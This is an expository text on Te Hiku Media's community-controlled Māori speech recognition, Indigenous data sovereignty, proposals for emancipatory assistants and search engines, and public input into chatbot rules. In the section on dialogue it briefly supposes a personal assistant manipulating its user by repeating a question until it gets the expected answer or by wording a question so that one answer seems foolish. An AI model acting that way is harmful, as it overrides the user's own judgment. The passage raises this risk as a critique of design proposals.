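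Te Hiku got around this by asking people to read sentences aloud, which learners can usually do even if they cannot write down what an elder says. Staff prepared sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and offered $5,000 to the group that recorded the most. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku had promised the speakers that they would still own their recordings and that it would only look after them. It then used the recordings to train an open-source model from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser.

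People sound different when they read aloud than when they talk, so later versions also needed recordings from the archive. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku's language specialists first decide whether a recording is suitable, since some knowledge is meant only for certain people. If it is, one specialist transcribes it and a senior colleague reviews the transcript. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, some of it in English. The work resembles what Sama's staff did in Nairobi, but these labellers also attend the meetings where people decide whether a model is good enough to release.

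### Measuring accuracy

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's output with a correct transcript of N words and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) or inserted (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognition model that makes six mistakes in a sixty-word answer has an error rate of 10%. Te Hiku's first model had a rate of 14%, according to the announcement of a talk at the University of Cambridge. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate fell from 27% for the first version to 10%. The two figures for the first model probably differ because the later test uses natural conversation.

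Te Hiku made that test itself and calls it Te Taumata. It contains 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers, including learners, young people and people who switch between te reo and English. The part that matters most to Te Hiku features four native speakers born before 1930.

Large companies often use a public test called FLEURS. Its te reo sentences are translations from Wikipedia, read by what seem to be only four people, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. The translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing the elders' speech, it scored worse on FLEURS.

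The commercial results below come from ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, a page advertising the company's own model, Scribe. They date from about mid-2025, so newer models may do better.

| Model | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku, first version | Te Taumata | 27% |
| Te Hiku, by 2024 | Te Taumata | 10% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 15.6% |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | FLEURS | 36.5% |
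| Google Gemini Flash 2 | FLEURS | 42.3% |
| Deepgram Nova 2 | FLEURS | 99.9% |

The 10% and the 15.6% come from different tests, so they do not show that Te Hiku's model is better than Scribe. Each organization also has an interest in the test it reports. Te Taumata is clearly more relevant for transcribing elders' interviews, while someone who wants to dictate a formal letter might learn more from FLEURS. Te Hiku's model is small, with 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with Whisper's 1,550 million.

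Companies have made more progress with written te reo. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Pam (2026), observes that ChatGPT answers questions fluently in the standardized te reo of schools and national television. That is useful to many learners, but the elders in Te Hiku's archive speak a regional variety with its own sounds and idioms, which the station exists to keep alive.

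### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki* (te reo for "guardian") of its data. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), it explains that it holds both the data and the tools made from them as a guardian rather than an owner. Any benefit should return to the people who provided the data. So the five tribes own the organization, the organization controls the models, and the contributors keep their rights in their own voices.

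The guardianship licence turns this into terms of use. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) summarizes the terms for outside developers who want to build on Te Hiku's language tools. They must first sign a legally binding agreement, and they may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data or to build collections of Māori language data. They can still make useful products within those limits. For example, one Māori-led company has worked on an app that lets learners practise their pronunciation without an audience. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings for processing remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its service.

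Te Hiku would not put its archive on YouTube or Facebook, because their terms would have let the companies use the recordings for their own purposes. It doesn't release its data openly, and it has parted with data scientists who, in Jones's words, "just want access to our data". When an American translation company asked te reo speakers and academics for voice recordings, Te Hiku's team called it "indigenous data theft", according to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Jones was equally hostile to the language-learning company Duolingo, which wanted to build te reo lessons from data supplied by Māori speakers.

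Te Hiku's data licence binds only those who sign it. By 2022 no other organization had used the licence, and it was uncertain whether a court would enforce it. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy. Te Hiku can withdraw its tools from a developer who breaks the agreement, but it has no such leverage over a company that copies te reo broadcasts from the web.

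### Decolonial AI and Indigenous data sovereignty

OpenAI did roughly that when it trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo, as Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. The te reo audio was only 0.2% of the total but more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku criticised the model in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). Willison (2023) quotes a passage questioning where such companies got their Indigenous data and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result.

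*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, offers a theory behind the word "colonisation". It argues that the patterns of power set up under colonial rule outlived it and now shape the AI industry. Data and cheap labour flow from former colonies and other marginal places to a few centres of power, where companies turn them into products. Most of the profits stay there, as does the authority to write the rules. The Nairobi data workers fit this account, as do products that companies first test in countries with weak legal protection. The proposed remedy includes having researchers at the centre learn from people at the margins about how to build AI, and enabling those people to organize for themselves.

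A colonial state made te reo scarce. Companies then collected recordings that survivors and their descendants had made to save the language, and can sell services based on those recordings to people who lost it. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's technology chief, compares this to "taking our land and selling it back to us".

The comparison is only partly right. Someone who loses land can no longer farm it, but Te Hiku still has any of its recordings that Whisper may have learned from. OpenAI also released Whisper for anyone to use for free. Māori did lose the chance to set conditions, including a share of the benefits and a check on quality before a machine began to reproduce their language. The theory explains this loss of authority better than it explains a loss of property.

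Indigenous data sovereignty is the corresponding political claim that Indigenous peoples should govern data that come from them or concern them, according to their own customs. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports this claim by recognising their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. According to MWC's *Data Sovereignty*, Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and practitioners, defines Māori data to include information "for, about or from" Māori, whoever collects it. By that definition, Whisper's 1,381 hours are Māori data even though an American company stores them.

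The right belongs to the group, whereas ordinary privacy law mainly protects individuals. A woman who records her family's genealogy can consent for herself, but not for the cousins who appear in it. Mühlhoff's work on prediction leads to a similar conclusion without reference to Indigenous custom, because data that some people share can expose others who shared nothing. Māori also have a historical reason to want control of their data. After wars in which the British killed thousands of Māori and took their land, colonial officials counted the tribes to see how well assimilation was working.

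### Being represented and being in charge

OpenAI could answer much of the criticism of Whisper's accuracy by hiring fluent speakers and adding better recordings. Māori users would benefit from the lower error rate, but they would still have no say in what the model was for, who could use it or whether it should exist.

Some of them have already contributed without control over the project. For Māori Language Week in 2017, a campaign by Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission gathered more than 67,000 place names so that an app could help people pronounce them. Google then told its partners that its voice platform could not recognize te reo, according to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022). The volunteers had no way to keep the project going, and people who want a project to end are no better off. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on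 a public forum for AI developers, a user named mmitchell proposed that Whisper's makers retrain it without Māori data. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of the English-only version.

Language specialists at Te Hiku can stop a release, and Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which they did. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. The blocked model had a lower error rate than the old one but had begun to write *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

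An average can easily hide such a failure. Suppose the old model makes 1,200 errors in 10,000 words. The new one avoids 400 of them but splits in two 100 regional words that the old model got right. Each split counts as two errors, one replaced word and one inserted word. The error rate still falls from 12% to 10%, even though the new model is worse at transcribing the regional words that the community's elders use.

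Te Hiku held the model back. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught it to write every "h" sound as an h. They added about 90 hours of speech with a lot of regional variation and over 500 hours of artificially mixed English and te reo, which solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. A company with a worldwide product might well have fixed the same fault, but Māori speakers would have depended on it to notice the fault and think it worth a delay.

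A community that controls its speech recognition also decides whose speech will be recognized less well. When Te Hiku's model improved on the elders' speech, it did slightly worse on bilingual speech and the speech of younger native speakers. Duncan and colleagues consider this acceptable because the community prioritizes the elders' sound. However, younger speakers and learners are more likely to use the technology, so a company that set its priorities by number of users would probably have chosen differently.

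### Money, machines and phones

Te Hiku's independence depends on other organisations' resources. It began with Mozilla's software and now uses a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. Lee reports that the model is 92% accurate in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on Nvidia's own blog. Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price and keeps it in a back room. Owning it is safer than renting from a cloud provider, which could raise its prices or cut off access by ending the contract. But the machine will eventually need replacing, and Te Hiku may not get another discount.

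The largest sum came from the government, which awarded $13 million to Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that the funding runs for seven years from 2020, so it is due to end around 2027. Māori can reasonably regard such money as repair for damage the state did. But if a later government can decline to renew it, Te Hiku still depends on the state, which once banned te reo from the classroom.

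Speech recognition is also one of the cheaper kinds of AI. A radio station can afford to build a model with 120 million parameters, but not a general chatbot like ChatGPT. A community could adapt a model released by a large company for far less money. It would then control the final stage of training and the terms of use, but the model would still depend on the company's choices of data and objectives. Smaller tools let communities be more independent. The IEEE Spectrum article, reproduced in Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), describes a separate Māori voice model that was built from less than eight hours of recordings and runs offline.

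People will encounter te reo mostly on their phones, if at all. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on the revival of Irish, says a community can build excellent speech recognition and still need to get it to users. Jones and Mahelona accept that they will eventually have to work with the large companies to get voice assistants to speak te reo, and they wrote the licence partly to prepare for those negotiations.

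### The cost of withholding data

Until there is such an agreement, withholding data keeps global companies from using Te Hiku recordings that could help improve their te reo pronunciation. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Jones calls it unacceptable that these companies still lag. Most of those who would benefit live outside Te Hiku's region, as do 84% of the five tribes' own members. Te Hiku acknowledges in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that Indigenous groups who hide knowledge for fear of exploitation may keep it from their own people, which stops it from being passed on. To address this, Te Hiku shares the archive through its own website and apps.

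Withholding recordings may also come too late. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on data and technology, said in Te Ao Māori News' *Can AI help keep te reo alive* (2025) that companies have already had the language. If so, refusing them good recordings may only mean that their models learn from bad ones. This argument is strong for ordinary te reo, which is all over the web, but much weaker for the speech of people born before 1930, nearly all of whom have died. Recordings of these speakers are hard to replace, so they give Te Hiku something to bargain with.

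Taiuru has also questioned Te Hiku's right to complain about the translation company Lionbridge. In an undated post, *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised*, he sees a conflict of interest, since both organizations wanted to digitize te reo. He argues that no person or tribe owns te reo, an official language that taxpayers support and campaigners fought to have everyone use. This view is close to the Catholic teaching that data are a common good. Taiuru still praises Te Hiku's work, and later proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

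Te Hiku can fairly reply that refusing to hand over an elder's interview does not prevent anyone from speaking te reo. Its ban on using the tools to build Māori language collections is harder to defend on those grounds. On its face, the ban also applies to a Māori group from another region that wants to transcribe its own elders and train its own model. That group would need permission from Te Hiku, in which it has no share. Duncan and colleagues admit that Te Taumata leans toward the speech of the Far North. Its bilingual part has ten men and three women because men do most of the speaking at the gatherings where Te Hiku recorded it. The five tribes have a real claim as a community to govern their archive, but they are only some of the Māori tribes, and who may speak for a wider group remains unsettled.

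In 2026 Māori leaders were still asking for more than licences. A law could bind companies that had signed no agreement with Te Hiku. In June, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported that Māori experts feared a new form of colonization without stronger protections. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported on a new partnership to build AI around Māori custom.

### Groups with no radio station

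Papa Reo aims to let smaller Indigenous communities create their own speech tools, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* in November 2025. Some of the technology transfers well. A Cook Islands researcher who started from Te Hiku's data reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of related speech. In a separate project, *Development of Automatic Speech Recognition for the Documentation of Cook Islands Māori*, a team transcribed four hours of speech and reached a word error rate of about 18% with an older statistical method. The Makah of the Pacific Northwest face a harder task. Their language has around a dozen speakers left, and a single word can express a whole English sentence, so existing methods may not work.

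The institutions are harder to copy than the software. Te Hiku had a thirty-year archive, elders who could set its purpose, and the trust of thousands of people. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population and have a treaty with the Crown to appeal to. Jason Edward Lewis, who helps run a network for Indigenous AI, says most other communities are too small for such "happy accidents".

Welfare applicants in Amsterdam have even less to build on, and they cannot withhold their data, because the city requires it before paying benefits. Even if they owned a fraud model, officials would still decide on their benefits.

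A group with institutions but no data of its own can still benefit from access to data that others collect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Māori tribes used a platform run by a trust of their national leaders' forum to see the government's vaccination figures. The tribes decided how to use the figures, and sent their outreach teams to the neighbourhoods that needed them. An organization of welfare claimants with similar access could find out which districts have the most needless investigations without waiting for a newspaper to obtain the numbers.

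## Assistants and search systems designed to free their users

Te Hiku can set the terms for its speech software because it builds the software itself, but most people find their news, jobs and loans through systems that belong to somebody else. Some researchers have designed what they call emancipatory assistants and search engines, which would give these people more power. Most of the designs are still plans, and none of the researchers has reported results from a working system. Restorative justice practitioners in the United States have helped write a test for one of the designs.

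### An assistant between the user and the platform

In *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning*, Kane, Young and colleagues (2021) describe an "emancipatory assistant", a machine-learning system that would stand between one person and the platforms she uses. They imagine a future called Informania, in which organizations use machine learning to monitor people everywhere and control their behaviour. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each platform optimizes results for millions of users and pays little attention to any one of them.

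In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Grant (2021) lists four faults that Kane and colleagues find in ordinary machine learning. Engineers optimize for outcomes that usually benefit the platform more than the user. They train models on records that may carry old biases. The models are hard to understand, and users seldom have a way to correct them.

A news feed tuned to maximize the time people spend on it can have all four. Suppose a warehouse worker wants to become a nurse. The platform's model estimates how likely she is to open each post and how many minutes she would spend on it if she did, then ranks the posts by the product of the two. Suppose she has also rated each post from 0 to 10 by how much it was worth her time.

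| Post | Chance she opens it | Minutes if she does | Expected minutes | Her rating | Chance × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two celebrities quarrel | 40% | 10 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Film of warehouse accidents | 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Guide to evening nursing courses | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Notice of a union meeting | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 |

The platform has room for two posts and shows her the quarrel and the accidents. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the general concern that platforms may get people to spend more time on them by driving excessive engagement, without giving them anything more valuable. The model has also learned from her years in a warehouse, so it is unlikely to predict an interest in nursing. She cannot see how the posts are ranked, and her ratings do not affect the ranking.

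To reverse the four faults, the assistant's engineers would optimize for this one user's aims, let her plans count as well as her past, show her why a post came first, and let her corrections change what follows. If the assistant multiplied the chance that she opens a post by her rating, it would choose the nursing guide and the accidents, whereas using her ratings alone would replace the accidents with the union meeting. Somebody has to choose between these formulas, and it is not obvious whether the assistant should rank union notices lower because she habitually ignores them.

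Kane and colleagues want the assistant to do more than rank posts. It would tell a platform that its user wants to change career, so that her job history no longer decides which jobs she sees. It would warn her when her goals conflict with the platform's and offer her articles unlike the ones she usually reads. It would also vary what it reveals about her, perhaps everything to her husband, a little less to her children and less still to an employer. If she wanted to buy a home, it would help her present herself to lenders to get a better price.

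The loan example shows a problem with freeing people one at a time. A lender who knows that assistants leave out unfavourable facts may treat any gap in an application as a bad sign, and people without an assistant could end up paying more. Grant also cites a survey in Norway, where almost everyone has internet access, that found the least educated people were the least aware of algorithms, so those who most need such an assistant may be the last to get one.

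### Freire's method and the platform's cooperation

The assistant's way of finding out what its user wants comes from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught poor adults to read in the early 1960s. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, he attacked what he called banking education, in which the teacher deposits knowledge and the students store it. He proposed that teacher and students together examine a problem from the students' lives. A reading lesson might start with the word *tijolo* (brick) and lead to a discussion of who builds houses and who gets to live in them. Freire wanted his students to learn to read and to see their poverty as something people had made and could change.

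The emancipatory assistant would likewise ask questions to help its user uncover her "authentic preferences and desires", and would then give the platform a way to include them in what it optimizes. In the feed example, the assistant might point out that she asked for nursing courses but spends most evenings on celebrity quarrels, and ask whether she would like to change that.

Grant explains that Kane and colleagues think Freire wanted oppressors and oppressed to educate each other, without an overthrow. This is a mild reading of his book, in which he calls for revolutionary change and insists that the oppressed must fight for their own liberation. Mutual education also depends on the platform's owners, who may learn exactly what the warehouse worker wants and still prefer to take four minutes of her time instead of one. Kane and colleagues allow for this. They want the assistant to work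 against a platform when necessary, and they expect Informania to dominate at first. In the longer term, they hope for a better balance of power, with a certification body and audit committees to keep the assistants up to standard.

However, an assistant can only rank the posts it receives. If the platform never sends the nursing guide, the assistant cannot show it, so the design would probably need a law giving users' software access to what the platform holds. Regulators could also regulate the platform's own objective. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* suggests that, under appropriate regulation, a platform's control over what people see could help balance its interests with their well-being. Such regulation would protect users who never install an assistant, but it would give them no more say in what counts as their well-being.

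*Next-Generation Information Systems Theorizing* (Burton-Jones, Butler and colleagues, 2021), written by the editors of the journal issue in which the proposal appeared, introduces it as a look into the future that offers principles for designers to use. The proposal is a theory for others to build on. Current AI models can read a feed and follow instructions about it far better than those of 2021, so it is now harder to ensure that the assistant serves its user's interests than to build the software, especially if the company that supplies it also sells advertising.

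### A research programme for search engines

Mitra (2025) wants to change the systems themselves. *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* is addressed to the researchers who work on search engines and recommender systems, a field known as information retrieval. Mitra defines the emancipatory version as the study and development of ways of accessing information that challenge all forms of human oppression, as part of wider movements with the same aim. The paper proposes seven projects:

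- protect search platforms from capture by governments or a few rich owners
- end the field's dependence on surveillance
- guard against manipulation, including personalized persuasion by AI
- prevent demeaning portrayals and unequal outcomes
- support teaching of Freire's kind
- reveal and reduce the environmental and human costs of the research
- build a community of researchers and activists who can sustain the work

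Mitra organizes this work around three tasks that the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright set for "emancipatory social science". Researchers first diagnose what is wrong with the world, then work out viable alternatives, and finally explain how to reach them.

Surveillance illustrates the sequence. The diagnosis is that search companies improve results by logging people's clicks and sometimes their cursor movements. This makes good search depend on watching people, and an authoritarian government could use the records against activists and journalists. One alternative is to develop search methods that work well without such records. Another is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it. The route to these alternatives is much less clear. A company that has the records gets better results from them, so somebody would have to fund a rival that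 does without them and persuade people to use it while it is still worse.

Mitra's agenda is weakest on this third task. The paper deliberately describes no particular future, and recommends starting with workshops where participants hear critiques, imagine alternatives, outline ways to reach them and discuss funding. But discussions of an early draft contributed to changes at a European conference on information retrieval, whose track on social good now requires papers to explain how the work is supposed to bring about change. This requirement is useful because, as Mitra observes, it is unclear how much the extensive research on fair search has changed the popular platforms. Mitra adds that a company which funds such research without using it is only improving its reputation.

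### Communities as builders

A year later, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) used Freire to argue against the idea that researchers can free anyone by building a better search engine. *Information Access of the Oppressed* compares the division between technologists and users to the one between teacher and student in banking education. It distinguishes the two groups by power more than skill, since users, unlike technologists, need somebody's permission to change a system. Freire wrote of well-meaning converts from the ruling class that "they talk about the people, but they do not trust them", and Mitra and colleagues apply this to technologists who want to rescue marginalized communities, including their own former selves.

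They call their alternative Freirean design. Its practitioners would leave a search platform unfinished so that communities could build their own search tools, moderation services and guided collections on it. A group might assemble a collection on the history of queer Dalits, who face prejudice for their sexuality and for their place at the bottom of the caste system. Other groups could combine that collection with their own without asking, but its makers could withdraw it from any combination they disliked. Technologists would explain the dangers of new technology to the communities and make the system easier to alter.

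This goes further than participatory design, in which users usually advise only until the design is fixed, and designers can reject their proposals. It is closer to how Te Hiku works, although Te Hiku already had an institution and a budget. An exhausted warehouse worker is unlikely to build a search engine after a shift. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that communities would need money for this work, and warn against extracting free labour from people who are already badly off.

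Freirean design is still a proposal, with eight open problems and no specification. Four of the problems concern how communities would run the platform, and the other four concern how they would protect it from capture, blocking, financial pressure and companies that take from it without giving anything back. Solving some of these problems makes others harder. For example, the communities would have to be able to remove images of child abuse quickly from the whole platform, but a censor could use the same tools. Mitra and colleagues can only speculate about how well the method would work with large numbers of communities.

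Some evidence comes from social media networks that already have no central owner. When many users left Twitter for Mastodon in 2022, they first had to choose among independently run servers, and many felt unequipped to choose. Mitra and colleagues conclude that a platform must not burden people with more choices than they can manage. They also accept that decentralized networks tend to reproduce existing hierarchies, so they want democratic governance with a mandate for emancipatory outcomes, informed by critical scholarship. The mandate protects minorities from a hostile majority, but it also means the founders decide in advance some of what the communities are supposed to decide.

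### Testing language models against practitioners' values

The most concrete of these projects is *AI for Abolition?* by Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025). The title refers to abolishing the American prison system and the interests that sustain it. Some people in the abolition movement practise restorative justice, which focuses on repairing harm instead of punishing it, or transformative justice, which also addresses the social conditions behind the harm. Practitioners often bring together the person who was hurt and the person responsible in a guided conversation called a circle. Wang and colleagues want to give them an AI system that supports this work.

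The team first interviewed nine practitioners, who had almost a hundred years of experience between them. Seven were people of colour. Six of the nine then joined the researchers for a "dreaming session". They checked the interview findings, heard a short introduction to AI and split into three groups. Each group received a conflict to mediate and imagined technology that would help.

The researchers drew six principles from this, including "violence creates more violence" and the idea that existing rules will sometimes be obstacles. They turned the principles into twelve questions to ask about a model's answer. These include whether the answer avoids the language of punishment and shame, whether it takes unequal power into account, and whether it recognizes when the courts or a university's complaints office would make matters worse.

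Suppose a practitioner asks for an agenda for a meeting between a shopkeeper and a boy who broke her window. A model would score badly if it listed things the boy must do, and better if it suggested asking each of them what happened and what would put it right. Some of the questions are easier to satisfy superficially, such as the one about using "folks" instead of "guys". A model could learn that vocabulary and still give advice that leaves the shopkeeper or the boy with no real say.

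In the planned test, annotators with expertise in social justice will compare pairs of answers, as raters do in preference training, and score each answer on every value from one to five. The team will check their judgments against those of specialists in the field. Each model will answer every prompt ten times so that the team can see whether its answers are consistent. The team named GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Change Agent for the first comparison, and planned to choose the simplest model that was good enough. In 2025 the team was still collecting examples of practitioners' work to base the prompts on, so it had no results on any model. The three best-known models on the list are now out of date, but the twelve questions would work just as well with their successors.

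The practitioners mostly wanted help with paperwork, preparation and reflection, and none of the tasks they chose would have the system deal directly with the people in a circle. But some tasks involve recording the sessions and analysing their tone. Someone who admits to a crime in a circle has a strong interest in whether a recording exists and who could demand it. Three of the four co-authors have experience of such processes, but the team recruited its nine interviewees as practitioners. By the standard of giving affected people authority, the team should ask people who have sat in circles before it builds the recording and tone analysis features.

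### False consciousness and adaptive preferences

One practitioner wanted statistics on how many people the work had helped, because funders ask for them in the "weird capitalist non-profit place that we exist in". The practitioner knows that an unequal relationship produced this preference. Critical theorists worry more about people who are unaware that their preferences were formed this way.

In an 1893 letter, Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, used the phrase "false consciousness" to describe thinkers who do not recognize the real forces behind their ideas. Later Marxists applied it to workers who accept a social order that harms them. In 1923, the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács argued that the true consciousness of a class is what its members would think if they fully understood their situation, and he gave the Communist Party the task of representing it. The political theorist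 Steven Lukes generalized the underlying idea in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective use of power is to keep people from having grievances.

The literature on adaptive preferences raises a similar problem without drawing on Marx. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People who cannot have something may stop wanting it without noticing the change, which Elster distinguished from deliberately deciding to want less. Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well deprived people live. Martha Nussbaum gave the example of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for years without protesting that only men could move up to better-paid work. A system that served only the preferences Jayamma expressed would not have helped her get that work.

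This leads to the paternalism objection. If oppression distorts what people want, their wishes are an unreliable guide to their interests, and someone else has to decide which wishes to discount. Whoever decides gains power over them and can dismiss their protests as another symptom of oppression. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can bully them in the name of their own freedom, and Lukács's party shows how readily the argument leads to such bullying.

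The judge may also be wrong. James C. Scott, an American political scientist who lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s, found that poor villagers deferred to the rich in public but mocked them in private, so what looked like acceptance was often prudence. The warehouse worker may likewise ignore union notices because she thinks her manager can see her screen. An assistant that diagnosed false consciousness and filled her feed with union news could get her fired.

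Ranking by a user's clicks does not avoid the problem, because the platform's past choices have shaped those clicks and an assistant that follows them passes that influence on. This weakens the objection as a defence of the existing feed, whose owners steer people without giving reasons, but it does not entitle the assistant's designers to replace the owners' judgment with their own.

### Dialogue and the power to overrule

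Freire answered that the people concerned have to reach the judgment themselves. The teacher raises a problem and may have a view on it, but the students can reject that view, and the teacher may be mistaken. Young, Zhu and Venkatesh, in *Emancipation Research in Information Systems*, likewise expect those who try to emancipate others to revise their own fallible beliefs. The philosopher Serene Khader proposes something similar for aid workers in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She points out that people who accept bad terms are often taking the best deal available to them. In her view, aid workers who suspect that someone would choose differently in better conditions should treat that suspicion as a reason to talk with the person about what they want and what stands in their way.

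Dialogue is a convincing reply when the parties can change each other's minds, but less convincing when one of them is a machine that holds years of records about the other. The assistant could repeat a question until its user gave the expected answer, or word it so that one answer seemed foolish. Freire's students also met as a group and could compare their experiences, whereas the user of a personal assistant talks to it alone. Twenty warehouse workers who discussed their feeds would be more likely than one worker alone to realize that none of them had seen the union's notice.

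Dialogue needs to come with the power to contest the result. Users should be able to see why the assistant promoted or hid a post, change its goals, switch it off, and take their data to a competitor. Kane and colleagues' certification and audits could cover what users cannot detect themselves. Auditors could, for instance, give the same goals to a thousand copies of an assistant and check whether the results favor one company's products. Users would also need seats on the body that sets the standard, or the power to judge their interests would only pass from the designers to the auditors.

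Mitra sees the same danger in search. The agenda rejects neutrality between oppressor and oppressed, but it also warns against letting platform owners define who belongs to which group. Freirean design gives that decision to the communities, where the same problem can arise. The elders of a religious community might build a search tool that hides information about contraception, and some of the women might agree with them. An emancipatory platform could not reasonably force those women to use a different tool. But it could make sure every member can search elsewhere without the elders finding out, so that women who disagree would not have to persuade the others first.

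The warehouse worker, too, may look at the nursing guide and the union notice, understand why her assistant suggested them, and still want the celebrity quarrel after a ten-hour shift. The assistant should then show it to her. If the shift leaves her too tired for anything else, she needs shorter hours, which have to come from her employer.

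## Public input into the rules that chatbots follow

A general chatbot answers millions of people with different aims, so its maker has to set common rules for it, such as how to discuss politics or when to refuse a request. Company staff usually write these rules, but between 2022 and 2025, three AI developers tried asking outsiders what the rules should be.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, let Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups that Google DeepMind held with people from historically marginalized groups. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had people in 19 countries rank a chatbot's answers.

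| | Anthropic and CIP | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 1,002 US adults | 44 people from four US groups | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Voted on short rules and proposed their own | Discussed sample conversations | Ranked four answers to each prompt and gave reasons |
| Result | 75 principles | 38 rules | Proposed changes to OpenAI's existing rules |
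| Measured effect | Less stereotyping by a test model | None, because the team trained no model | About 80% agreement with the existing rules |
| Final decision | Anthropic, on what to use in its product | Researchers, on the wording of the rules | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

### A vote on a chatbot's principles

Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly by Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Engineers then use these choices in place of human raters' choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than crowdworkers' choices. As of 2023, however, Anthropic's own employees had compiled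 the list.

The experiment ran on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. A survey company recruited adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not match for race with its tools. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted off-topic statements. This requirement improved the statements but excluded many people whom chatbots affect, who might include job applicants screened by a chatbot who have never talked about chatbots with anyone.

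Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP's moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that changing the AI's principles could not fulfill, such as reporting illegal activity. From the remaining 275 statements, the researchers took those with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, lists many of these judgment calls and says the team was unsure about some of them.

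### The group-aware consensus score

"Broadest support" did not mean the most votes. Polis sorts participants into clusters of people who vote alike. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each cluster would agree, and multiplied the results:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in cluster 1) × P(agree in cluster 2) × …

The score lies between 0 and 1, and strong opposition in a single cluster pulls it close to 0. The table shows three invented statements put to a cluster of 900 people and a cluster of 100.

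| Statement | Agree, cluster of 900 | Agree, cluster of 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular only in the large cluster | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.10 |
| Fairly popular in both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Opposed by a few people in each | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.89 |

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.1 gives 0.09. The table shows 0.10 because Polis adds two imaginary votes to each cluster, one for the statement and one against, so that a few real votes cannot produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

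In a simple vote the first statement would beat the second, but by this score it loses badly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* overlooks this safeguard when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Polis found two clusters in the experiment, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid entries. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement that was equally popular in both clusters needed about 85% of each to agree. Any statement failed if more than about 28% of either cluster disagreed or chose "pass".

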